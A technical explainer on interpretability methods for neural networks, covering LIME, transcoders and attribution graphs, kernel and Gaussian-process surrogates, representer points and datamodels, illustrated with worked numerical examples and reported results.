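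A user can fix any two of coverage, complexity and fidelity and then look for the best achievable value of the third. For instance, a doctor who can take in only five features might ask for the most faithful five-feature surrogate for patients similar to the current one. Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend fitting surrogates for a range of region sizes instead of relying on one. They prefer wide coverage when the surrogate remains faithful enough, since an accurate surrogate for a tiny region may be of little use.

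### LIME, step by step

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, is the best-known local surrogate method. It first breaks the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes many copies of the input, each with randomly chosen parts removed (or greyed out, for an image), and records the network's output for each copy.

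Next, LIME weights each copy by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Finally, it selects at most K parts and fits a linear model that gives each a positive or negative weight. This hard limit on the number of parts serves as the complexity penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 to explain an image classifier.

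For example, suppose a network estimates how likely a film review is to be positive, and a review includes the phrase "not good". The network gives 0.1 for the full text, 0.9 if we delete "not", 0.3 if we delete "good" and 0.5 if we delete both. If all four versions count equally, the best linear model gives "good" a weight of +0.1, which suggests that the word made the review look more positive. But if the neighbourhood is so narrow that the version with both words missing hardly counts, the weight of "good" is about −0.2. The sign changes because "good" lowers the score when "not" is present and raises it when "not" is absent, and a linear model has to average the two effects or ignore one.

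The random sampling can also change the answer. A 20-word text has about a million versions with some words missing, so LIME tries only some of them. If the sample for our review missed the version without "good" but included the other three, the weight of "good" would be +0.4.

Poyiadzi and colleagues measured this variation by drawing 500 samples of 200 points at each region size and fitting a surrogate to each sample. As the region grew, the surrogates became less accurate on average and their accuracy varied slightly more. Near a region size where a coefficient changes sign, two people running the same method could disagree about whether a feature counts for or against the prediction.

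Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, removing patches won't reveal the reason, because the tint is everywhere. And if the network's behaviour is far from linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear model. They suggest estimating the linear model's fidelity on the altered copies and showing the estimate to the user with the explanation.

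A LIME explanation can still expose a bad reason for a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of new posts correctly. For one post, LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was a support vector machine, not a deep network, but LIME works the same way for both because it uses only their outputs.

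### A more flexible local surrogate

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) replaces LIME's linear model with the aim of improving fidelity. The method fits an ordinary decision tree to the weighted copies, then converts it into a small neural network with a unit for each split and each leaf. The conversion makes every hard yes-or-no split gradual. This makes the surrogate a poor match at first, so the method adjusts it by gradient descent until its outputs are close to the original network's.

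The method was tested on networks with four hidden layers, trained on eight tabular datasets. Fidelity was measured with R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate predicts no better than a constant would.

| Dataset | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
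| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Covertype | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The neural decision tree was the most faithful surrogate on seven datasets, and the linear model was the most faithful on Ames Housing. But on Wine, Digits and Covertype, even the best surrogate missed more than a third of the variation near the input. These figures are most informative when measured on new copies of the input, because a flexible surrogate can more easily overfit the copies it was trained on.

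The new surrogate's explanations also varied more between runs. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos repeated each explanation with different random copies and compared the results by cosine similarity. On Digits, the average similarity was 0.98 for the linear model and 0.82 for the neural decision tree. They argue that these differences reflect the surrogate's ability to capture finer patterns and don't mean it is inferior. That may be true, but someone who runs the method once can't tell which parts of the explanation would change on a second run. Stability also doesn't guarantee fidelity. On California Housing, the linear model scored 0.999 for stability but accounted for only 30% of the variation.

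Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say that the surrogate tree remains readable because we can trace a path from its root to a leaf. But with gradual splits, an input can partly activate several leaves, so a single path may not account for the whole prediction. Frosst and Hinton had avoided this problem by using only the most likely leaf.

### Surrogates for parts of a language model

A short decision tree or a list of weighted words can't reproduce everything a large language model does, so researchers have built surrogates for the model's parts and linked them together.

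A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector for each one through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between tokens. A small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token's vector separately. The MLP's individual units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to many unrelated things.

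Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train a surrogate called a transcoder to imitate one MLP. It receives the same input, x, and computes

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), output = W₂z + b₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector, a row of W₁, determines how strongly x activates the feature, and its decoder vector, a column of W₂, determines what the feature adds to the output. Training leaves the language model unchanged and again minimises a fidelity loss plus a complexity penalty. The loss is the squared difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's, and the penalty is λ times the sum of the activations. The penalty pushes most activations to zero, so only a few features are active for any one token.

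A transcoder usually has far more units than the MLP it imitates. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studies the Qwen-3 family of language models using transcoders with 163,840 features each. A transcoder is simpler only in that fewer features are active for each token and each feature is easier to interpret.

Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for 50 random transcoder features and 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, an older tool that breaks down a vector of activations instead of imitating an MLP. Without knowing which tool each feature came from, they found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and a possible one in eight more, compared with 38 and eight for the autoencoder. The samples are small, so the result suggests only that the two tools' features are about equally easy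 to interpret. The researchers measured the transcoder's fidelity by replacing the MLP with it and checking how much worse the language model became at predicting the next token.

Transcoders also make it easier to see how features affect one another. Ignoring any path through attention, an earlier feature's contribution to a later one is

(earlier feature's activation) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector).

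The activation depends on the text, but the dot product is the same for every text. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 2 contributes 1, and an activation of 0 contributes nothing. An ordinary MLP has no such fixed connection, because the effect of its input on its output changes from one text to the next. We can even guess a feature's meaning from the fixed weights, without any example passages. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the tokens with the strongest direct effect on one feature included "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", so the feature seems to detect Eastern European surnames.

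With a separate transcoder for each layer, similar features often appear in several layers, which makes a diagram of their connections long and repetitive. A cross-layer transcoder addresses this by letting each feature contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and every later one. The sum of contributions from features in a layer and all earlier layers then approximates that layer's MLP output. In an 18-layer model, this takes 171 sets of decoder vectors instead of 18. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for a language model with about a billion parameters. Training took 17 hours on eight high-end GPUs.

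### Replacement models and attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder to build a replacement model, a copy of the language model in which the transcoder's approximations replace all the MLP outputs. The copy computes attention as the original does. Small errors in early layers can affect all later layers, and the copy's top next-token prediction matches the original's only about half the time.

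For a closer match on a single prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that they first run the original model on the prompt and save the factors it uses to rescale its vectors, along with its attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others. The local replacement model reuses these saved values instead of computing its own. At each layer it also adds an error term, the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's approximation.

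Suppose an MLP's output for one token is (3, 1) and the transcoder gives (2.5, 1.2). Adding an error term of (0.5, −0.2) makes the two match exactly. With this correction at every layer, the local replacement model reproduces all of the original's activations on that prompt. It would do so even if the transcoder always output zero, because the error term would then be (3, 1). The exact match is therefore not evidence that the features explain the computation. How well they explain it depends on how much of the output comes from the error terms, which correct the output without explaining how the MLP produced it. The error terms are also specific to the prompt, so those computed for one prompt generally won't work for another.

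An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. According to *circuit-tracer*, a software library for making these graphs, arrows run from the prompt's tokens, the active features and the error terms to other features and to the scores for possible next tokens. Each arrow is labelled with the size of its direct effect. These effects add up because the attention patterns and rescaling factors are fixed, so the arrows into a feature account for its activation. Software then removes the least important nodes and arrows, since a full graph would be too large to read.

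Error terms have arrows going out but none coming in, so a path traced back from the answer stops when it reaches one. Two common measures, the replacement score and the completeness score, fall as error terms account for more of a graph. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for their transcoders. When GPT-2 was prompted for the opposite of "large", the replacement score for its answer was 0.77. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) therefore says that attribution graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output.

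Researchers can test an explanation from a graph by changing a feature's activation, for example by setting it to zero, and checking whether the language model's output changes as the graph predicts. The graph can show that information from one token reached another, but it can't show why the model attended to the first token, because the attention patterns are taken directly from the original model.

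## Can one explanation be both example-based and a surrogate?

Yes, a kernel surrogate is both. It approximates a network and makes each prediction by adding up contributions from the training examples. These contributions form an example-based explanation of the surrogate's whole output, though not necessarily of the network's.

The surrogate uses a kernel, k, to measure how similar the query x is to each of the N training examples. For each class, it multiplies every similarity by a learned weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias:

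output = w₁·k(x, x₁) + … + w_N·k(x, x_N) + b.

In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) divide the bias equally among the training examples. The attribution score of example i is then wᵢ·k(x, xᵢ) + b/N, and the scores add up exactly to the output.

Suppose there are three training examples. For the class "cat", their weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and the bias is 0.3, so each example gets 0.1 of it. If their similarities to the query are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, their scores are:

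- 2 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9
- −1 × 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3
- 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2

The total is 1.8, which is the surrogate's output for "cat". The example with a score of −0.3 might be a picture of a dog, since resembling a dog is evidence against being a cat. Each class has its own weights, so the same picture could raise the output for "dog". A function called softmax then converts the outputs for all the classes into probabilities.

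### Taking the similarities from the network

The scores add up with any kernel, even one that only compares raw pixels. But a surrogate meant to explain a particular network should take its similarities from that network. Engel and colleagues compute them from the gradients of the network's outputs, using approximations to the empirical neural tangent kernel.

This kernel measures how much a small parameter step that raises the output for one input would also raise it for another. Suppose the squaring network has a single parameter θ and computes θx², and that training has set θ to 1. The gradient of the output with respect to θ is x², which is 2.25 at x = 1.5 and 4 at x = 2. The kernel is the product of these two gradients, 9. If we raise θ by 0.1 times the gradient at x = 2, or 0.4, the output at x = 1.5 rises by 0.4 × 2.25 = 0.9, which is 0.1 times the kernel.

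Unlike an influence function, the tangent kernel needs no label for the query, because it uses gradients of the outputs instead of the loss.

In theory, a network with infinitely wide layers is equivalent to a kernel machine that uses the neural tangent kernel. This equivalence doesn't hold for real networks, because their layers have finite width and they learn new features during training. A related result covers finite networks by adding up the kernel over every step of training (the path kernel), but Engel and colleagues used only the finished network, so whether their surrogates match a given network has to be measured.

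The full kernel compares every class output for one input with every class output for another. With 50,000 training images and ten classes, it is a table of 500,000 rows and 500,000 columns, or 250 billion entries. The trace neural tangent kernel compares only matching classes ("cat" with "cat", "dog" with "dog") and adds up the results, which reduces the table to 2.5 billion entries. If g_c(x) is the gradient of the output for class c, and g(x) is all the class gradients joined end to end, the trace kernel is

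k(x, x′) = Σ_c g_c(x)·g_c(x′) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(x′)‖).

Dividing by the lengths makes this a cosine similarity.

The gradients are also very long, so a random projection shortens each one to 10,240 numbers. Each number is a randomly weighted sum of the original entries, and the projection roughly preserves the angles between gradients. The projected pseudo-kernel saves more computation by summing a network's class outputs before taking the gradient, so each input needs one gradient instead of one per class. Summing may discard useful information, because softmax gives the same probabilities when every class output rises by the same amount.

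The projected kernels are much faster to compute. On one high-end GPU, the trace kernel for ResNet-18, an image classifier, took 389 hours, the projected trace kernel took 1.12 hours, and the projected pseudo-kernel took 7.4 minutes. For BERT-base, a language model, they took 1,200 hours, 22 minutes and 12 minutes, respectively. Engel and colleagues now think they computed the full trace kernel inefficiently, so the true gap may be smaller. They recommend the projected trace kernel for networks with few outputs. It requires more computation as the number of outputs grows, so the pseudo-kernel may be the only practical choice for a model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

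### How closely did the surrogates match?

Most of the surrogates in the previous section copy the network's outputs. This one takes only its kernel from the network and learns its weights from the original training labels, so its outputs aren't guaranteed to match the network's closely.

To check, Engel and colleagues used Kendall's τ. For every test input, they recorded the probability that the network and the surrogate each gave to the correct class. For any pair of inputs, the two models either agree or disagree about which input has the higher probability. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. It is 1 if the two models rank all the inputs identically and 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

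These are the results for the trace kernel. Each of the first four rows is an average over 100 networks, and the last is an average over four.

| Network | Task | Network's accuracy | Surrogate's difference (points) | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Two digits | 99.64% | +0.03 | 0.708 |
| Convolutional | Two digits | 98.4% | −0.2 | 0.857 |
| Convolutional | Two CIFAR-10 classes | 94.94% | −2.1 | 0.711 |
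| Convolutional | Two kinds of clothing | 97.95% | −2.2 | 0.882 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 93.07% | −0.28 | 0.776 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 93.33% | −0.29 | 0.786 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 93.91% | −0.4 | 0.700 |
| BERT-base | Grammatical or not | 83.4% | −0.1 | 0.78 |

A τ of 0.700 means that the models agree on 85% of pairs, and a τ of 0.882 means that they agree on 94%.

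A kernel surrogate can be about as accurate as the network and still rank the images quite differently, so comparing accuracy, as earlier studies often did, isn't enough to judge it. For ResNet-18, the surrogates using the trace kernel and the projected pseudo-kernel both came within about 0.3 percentage points of the network's accuracy, but τ was 0.776 for the trace kernel and only 0.407 for the pseudo-kernel.

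Kendall's τ is also imperfect because it ignores the size of the outputs. A surrogate could have a τ of 1 and still give much lower probabilities than the network. The attribution scores add up to the surrogate's output, which may differ from the network's. Engel and colleagues fitted a separate S-shaped or straight-line function to convert one model's outputs into the other's.

The τ expected by chance can also be well above zero. Engel and colleagues imagine two independent models that nearly always classify inputs correctly as 0 or 1. Both rank almost every 1 above almost every 0, so τ is about 0.5 even if their rankings within each class are unrelated. This baseline doesn't apply directly to the ten-class networks, where τ compares probabilities for the correct class. But two separately trained networks may well give the correct class a lower probability on the same images, so the τ between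 a network and an independently trained copy would be a better baseline than zero.

Because τ covers only one class per input, Engel and colleagues added a measure of shared errors. It is the number of inputs that both models assign to the same wrong class, divided by the number that at least one model gets wrong. The table compares six kernels on both measures.

| Kernel | ResNet-18: τ | ResNet-18: shared errors | BERT: τ | BERT: shared errors |
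|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0.776 | 0.75 | 0.809 | 0.67 |
| Trace, not normalised | 0.658 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Projected trace | 0.737 | 0.77 | 0.800 | 0.61 |
| Projected pseudo-kernel | 0.407 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Embeddings from many layers | 0.768 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Last embedding | 0.630 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

The trace kernel has the highest τ for both networks, and the projected version comes close with a fraction of the computation. But the kernel based on BERT's last embedding has one of the lowest τ values and the highest share of errors in common with the network. Engel and colleagues admit that the measure of shared errors makes it harder to say which kernel is best.

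Engel and colleagues also fitted the surrogates to the networks' outputs instead of the labels. For ResNet-18, this lowered τ from 0.776 to 0.442 with the trace kernel but raised it from 0.407 to 0.671 with the projected pseudo-kernel. For BERT, τ fell with every kernel. They suspect that labels usually work better because the surrogate then solves the same problem that the network solved in training. The size of the drop for BERT is still puzzling, because BERT classified more than 99% of its training examples correctly, so its predicted classes were almost the same as the labels. A surrogate's fidelity evidently depends heavily on how we fit it, not only on the kernel.

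Even a good match on ordinary images may not extend to unusual ones. Engel and colleagues trained small networks to distinguish 1s from 7s and used the networks' tangent kernels in support vector machines, another type of kernel model. The support vector machines were much easier to fool with slightly altered images than the networks were.

### Tracing poisoned training data

Engel and colleagues also tested the kernels on a network with a known flaw. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled those images "deer". The trained network then classified nearly every test image with a yellow square as a deer.

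The surrogates mostly matched this network less well than they had matched the others. For the trace kernel, τ was 0.643 on normal test images and 0.569 on images with the square. The projected pseudo-kernel had the highest τ on images with the square, 0.665. The surrogate based on the last embedding was 81 percentage points less accurate than the network on these images, so it did not reproduce the network's response to the square.

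To find the poisoned test images, Engel and colleagues looked up the five training images most similar to each test image and flagged it if at least three of the five were poisoned. With five of the six kernels, this caught at least 99.97% of the poisoned test images, and at least 99.7% of the flagged images were poisoned. With the sixth kernel, the last embedding, it caught about half, and fewer than 2% of the flagged images were poisoned.

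The unnormalised trace kernel did almost perfectly on this test, although its surrogate had a τ of only 0.125 on the poisoned images. The search uses the kernel's similarities but not the surrogate's weights, so a kernel can find the training images behind a network's mistake even when its surrogate matches the network poorly.

### Do a few examples suffice?

For ResNet-18, Engel and colleagues plotted the scores of all the training images for a selection of test images. They never found a few training images that dominated a prediction, and the output came mostly from thousands of small contributions.

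CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of each class. Suppose a surrogate's output for "dog" is 10 and the dog images contribute about 0.002 each. Five images that each contribute ten times as much would together account for 0.1, or 1% of the output. A reader who saw only those five might think they determined the output. Engel and colleagues conclude that showing the top few images without the rest of the distribution is potentially misleading.

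A short list can also leave out the examples that count against a class. ResNet-18 classified a picture of an inflatable boat as a frog. In the surrogate, the largest contributions came from cat images and favoured "cat", but images of other classes lowered the output for "cat" so much that "frog" had the highest output, so no selection of similar frog images would explain the prediction. The surrogate doesn't always agree with the network. For a picture of a horse in front of a trailer, the network predicted "horse" and the surrogate predicted "truck".

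*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) notes that people traditionally regard nearest-neighbour predictors as self-interpretable because a subset of the training data determines each answer. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a nearest-neighbour method for deep networks that aims for "highly concentrated example attributions".

Both results can hold because they describe different predictors. A kernel surrogate adds up the similarities to every training example, while a nearest-neighbour predictor uses only a few of them. The choice of kernel also matters. Engel and colleagues think normalising the gradients spreads the scores out, since most scores fell within a much narrower range without it.

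The one-parameter squaring network shows that two surrogates can both match a network exactly and still credit different training examples. The tangent kernel is x²·x′². If we give the training example x′ = 2 a weight of ¼ and the other examples a weight of zero, the surrogate's output is ¼ × 4x² = x², which matches the network everywhere. Giving −2, −1, 1 and 2 a weight of 1/10 each also produces x². At x = 1.5, where the output is 2.25, the first surrogate attributes the whole output to the example 2, while the second attributes 0.9 to each of −2 and 2 and 0.225 to each of −1 and 1.

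The spread of a surrogate's scores is therefore weak evidence about how many training examples the network depends on. Someone who needs a short list of examples could use a nearest-neighbour model as the surrogate. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), example-based methods for large datasets typically use a proxy of this kind. Engel and colleagues suggest trying a nearest-neighbour model with their kernels. As with wrapper boxes, the list would fully explain only the surrogate's answer.

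### Gaussian processes that imitate a network

A Gaussian process also predicts from similarities, and it estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It uses a set of reference examples whose values, v, are already known. If K is the table of similarities among the reference examples, k(x) lists their similarities to the query, and σ² allows for noise, the prediction is

k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ v.

The expression after k(x)ᵀ gives one weight per reference example, so the prediction is again a weighted sum of similarities. Suppose the only reference example has a value of 2 and a similarity of 1 to itself, and σ² is 0.25. For a query with a similarity of 0.5 to that example, the prediction is 0.5 × 2/1.25 = 0.8. Its variance, which measures uncertainty, is 1 − 0.5²/1.25 = 0.8. For a query with a similarity of 0, the prediction is 0 and the variance rises to 1.

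Akbarnejad, Bigras and Ray (2021), in *GPEX, A Framework For Interpreting Artificial Neural Networks*, fit one Gaussian process to each output of a trained network without changing the network. Each Gaussian process uses training images as reference examples and the network's outputs for those images as their values. Additional neural networks convert images into feature vectors, and the inner product of two vectors measures how similar the images are. Training adjusts these additional networks until the Gaussian processes reproduce the original network's outputs. It gives mismatches the most weight where the Gaussian process is least uncertain.

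GPEX is a surrogate in the usual sense because it learns from the network's outputs. The drawback is that its similarities come from newly trained networks. These may reach the same outputs as the original network while treating different pairs of images as alike, so the neighbours GPEX finds may not be close together in the original.

Akbarnejad and colleagues tested GPEX on classifiers for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, microscope images of colon tissue, and pictures of dogs and wolves. They report an almost perfect match on all but the dogs and wolves, a dataset of only 2,000 images. But they measured the match with the Pearson correlation, which reflects how close the paired outputs lie to a straight line. A high value is weaker evidence than it looks, because Engel and colleagues' imaginary pair of independent, accurate models would also have a correlation close to 1. The remaining disagreements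 were mostly on images where several of the network's outputs were nearly tied or all were close to zero.

GPEX usually needed many reference images to match a network. When Akbarnejad and colleagues used small random subsets of the training images, the match depended heavily on which images they drew. They suggest that a small, carefully chosen set might work. If so, a faithful surrogate could be much sparser than the ones Engel and colleagues built.

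For each prediction, GPEX shows the ten most similar training images and highlights the regions that make them similar. In the dog and wolf pictures, these regions often contained collars, people, toys or coloured backgrounds, which suggests that the network relied on things that seldom appear with wolves. The ten images are only a partial explanation, because the prediction uses all the reference images.

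The neighbours also helped to find wrong labels. Akbarnejad and colleagues flipped 45% of the training labels for CIFAR-10's images of cars and horses, which reduced a classifier's accuracy to 64.8%. They then simulated a user who checked the training images nearest to misclassified test images and corrected any wrong labels. Accuracy after retraining approached 90% once the user had checked about 4,000 images with GPEX, compared with about 7,000 with representer points.

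### One surrogate for a family of networks

Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, use Gaussian processes to study what networks of the same design have in common. They train many networks from different random starting parameters and look for the kernel that makes the networks' predictions most probable. The kernel has relatively few settings, and people can interpret some of them directly. A lengthscale, for example, shows how far an input feature has to change before the output changes much.

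This kind of surrogate describes a network's general tendencies more than its individual outputs. Earlier research had found that networks learn smooth, slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones. Li and colleagues trained 20 networks on sums of waves and fitted kernels at several stages of training. The early kernels contained only low frequencies, while the later ones also contained high frequencies.

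The surrogate can also estimate leave-one-out effects without retraining. Once we have inverted the similarity table K, the Gaussian process's prediction for example i without that example is

yᵢ − [K⁻¹y]ᵢ / [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ,

where y lists the examples' values. Suppose two examples have the values 3 and 2, a similarity of 0.5 to each other and a similarity of 1 to themselves. For the example with the value 3, the formula gives 3 − 2.67/1.33 = 1. Predicting from the other example alone gives the same answer, 0.5 × 2 = 1.

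Li and colleagues compared such estimates with actual retraining for ten networks that had learned a curve with one input. Training points with higher estimated influence tended to have larger effects when left out, although the surrogate seemed to overestimate the influence of points at one edge of the data. This is encouraging, but a curve with one input is a much easier test than an image classifier.

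They also compared the lengthscales learned from a dataset with those learned from the networks' predictions. Where the two differed more, the networks usually had a larger gap between test error and training error. In a larger experiment with 32 network designs, this pattern held for five of seven datasets. All the experiments used feed-forward networks that predict numbers. The method also requires training many networks before fitting the surrogate.

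### Kernels that compare selections of training data

Two studies from 2026 use kernel surrogates to predict how well a model will do if trained on a particular selection of data, so the kernel compares selections instead of individual inputs.

A kernel helps here because the effects of training examples don't simply add up. In the earlier case of a photograph that appears twice in the training set, suppose removing both copies raises the loss by 1 but removing only one changes nothing. A linear surrogate that gives each copy a fixed effect has to set both effects to zero to match the single removals, so it wrongly predicts that removing both changes nothing. A surrogate with a suitable kernel can learn the combined effect.

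*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) applies this idea to whole training tasks. It reports 25% higher correlation with leave-one-out estimates than existing attribution methods. On the language model Qwen3-8B, it reports an 18% improvement in attribution accuracy for sentiment classification and mathematical reasoning. *Structured Kernel Surrogate Models for Multimodal Attribution* (2026) applies the idea to parts of examples, such as a picture or its caption. It scores each part by comparing the predicted loss with and without that part, keeping the rest of the selection fixed.

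These surrogates explain how a model's performance depends on its training data. Neither study retests the kind of surrogate that Engel and colleagues built, which has to reproduce a trained network's predictions for individual inputs.

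## Must the original network be refitted?

The original network does not always need to be refitted. Embedding searches, influence functions and HD-Explain leave it unchanged. LIME and the kernel surrogates of Engel and colleagues also leave it unchanged, but they fit a separate model. Other methods retrain the network's last layer, or train many new copies of the whole network on different parts of the data. Retraining takes computation, and the resulting explanation may describe a different network from the one that made the prediction.

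### Retraining the last layer

Most classifiers end with a linear layer, which multiplies the last hidden layer's embedding, f, by a table of weights, Θ, to give one output per class. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) showed that these outputs sometimes split exactly into contributions from the training examples. The split requires training to minimise the average loss plus an L2 penalty, and to reach a point where the gradient with respect to Θ is zero. The penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights in Θ.

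For training example i, let fᵢ be its embedding and eᵢ the gradient of its loss with respect to the network's outputs. By the chain rule, the gradient of its loss with respect to Θ is eᵢfᵢᵀ. The gradient of the penalty is 2λΘ. Setting the total to zero gives

(1/n)·Σ eᵢfᵢᵀ + 2λΘ = 0,

and therefore

Θ = Σ αᵢfᵢᵀ, where αᵢ = −eᵢ/(2λn).

The last layer is thus a weighted sum of training embeddings. Multiplying it by the query's embedding gives

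outputs for the query = Σ αᵢ(fᵢ·f).

Yeh and colleagues call each term a representer value. A positive value raises a class's output and a negative value lowers it. The value is large only if both αᵢ and the dot product of the two embeddings are large. αᵢ is large when the loss on the training example is still sensitive to the output. Without a penalty, λ is zero and the formula for αᵢ is undefined because it divides by λ.

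Suppose the embedding is a single number and the last layer has one weight, w. Two training examples have embeddings 1 and 2 and labels 3 and 4.5. If the loss is half the squared error and λ is 0.25, the best w is 2. The errors are −1 and −0.5, so the αs are 1 and 0.5. A query with embedding 3 gets an output of 6, and each example contributes 3.

If we train the same layer without the penalty, the best w is 2.4 and the output is 7.2. The two contributions of 3 add up to 6, not 7.2.

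An ordinary network has the same problem if it was trained without such a penalty or training stopped early. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that representer point selection could count as an intrinsic method because it depends on how people set up the model.

For an existing network, Yeh and colleagues keep everything up to the last hidden layer and retrain only Θ, with the penalty. They use the network's own outputs as targets instead of the labels, to keep the new layer close to the old one. A smaller λ allows a closer match, but training may take longer to converge. In our example, reducing λ to 0.0025 moves w from 2 to about 2.395, so the output for the query becomes 7.19.

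The choice of targets can also change how the training examples rank, even when the refitted network is identical. If we keep λ at 0.25 and fit our one-weight layer to the old outputs, 2.4 and 4.8, the best w is again 2, but the contributions are 1.2 and 4.8 instead of 3 and 3.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier and found a correlation of almost 1 between the actual class probabilities and those computed from the weighted sums. However, most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which makes a high correlation easy to get. The gain in speed is clearer, since refitting took about seven seconds and each explanation then took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions.

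### Explaining the original layer after all

*Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (Sui, Wu and Sanner, 2021) raised two objections to this method. One is that it explains the refitted network, and the explanation depends on the penalty. For one CIFAR-10 image, four penalty strengths gave three different top-ranked training images.

They also found that the method gave nearly the same explanation for every image in a predicted class. Four test images received the same three training images in the same order. For a few training images, the part of the score that doesn't depend on the query, αᵢfᵢ, was so large that they ranked highest whatever the query was.

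This finding complicates an example from Yeh and colleagues. Their animal classifier mistook 12 antelopes for deer, and the same four training images were among the strongest negative examples for all 12. These images showed antelopes with other animals and were labeled as the other animal. Yeh and colleagues concluded that the labels had taught the network to suppress "antelope". That's plausible, but the method might have returned the same four images for antelopes that the network classified correctly.

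Sui and colleagues propose an alternative, RPS-LJE, that needs no penalty. It assumes that the trained last layer, Θ†, is near a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero. It takes one small step uphill from there, to a nearby layer Θ*, where the loss is slightly higher. A first-order expansion of the gradient around Θ* then gives a formula for getting back:

Θ† ≈ Θ* − (1/n)·Σ H⁻¹gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss at Θ* and H is the curvature of the average loss there. This expresses the original layer as a sum over training examples. Multiplying by the query's embedding splits the original network's output in the same way, with the output at Θ* divided equally among the examples.

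In the one-weight example, the unpenalised network has w = 2.4. Suppose the uphill step takes us to 2.5. The curvature is 2.5, and the formula moves w by +0.1 for the first example and −0.2 for the second, which brings us back to 2.4. For the query with embedding 3, these moves are worth +0.3 and −0.6. Half of the output at 2.5 is 3.75, so the scores are 4.05 and 3.15. They add up to 7.2, the original output. (The match is exact here because the loss is quadratic. For a real classifier it is approximate.)

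The equal shares don't affect the ranking, so the order of the examples depends on H⁻¹gᵢ, much as it does with an influence function for the last layer. Sui and colleagues noted the resemblance and found that the two methods gave similar explanations for images. Changing the size of the uphill step made little difference over the range they tried.

The RPS-LJE paper measures the gain by flipping 20% to 30% of the labels in three datasets and checking how quickly each method finds the errors. On images of cars and horses, RPS-LJE did about 3% better than the original method, finding around 60 more wrong labels. It also did slightly better than influence functions. These differences are small, and finding wrong labels doesn't test whether an explanation is faithful to the original network. The main arguments for RPS-LJE are its derivation and examples in which it gave different test images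 different explanations.

### Training many copies

The methods above estimate the effect of a training example from one network. We could instead train networks with and without the example and compare them. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) do this for all the examples at once by fitting a surrogate to the training process. The surrogate takes a list of the examples used for training and predicts what the resulting network will do on one fixed query.

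They draw a random half of the training set, train a network on it from scratch and record the network's margin on the query, which is the output for the correct class minus the highest output for any other class. After many repetitions, they fit a linear model:

predicted margin = θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over the examples in the subset.

The weight θᵢ is the attribution score of example i. A penalty pushes most weights towards zero, on the assumption that a prediction doesn't depend on every training example. Without the penalty, a datamodel fitted to 300,000 networks had a larger error than a well-tuned one fitted to 10,000.

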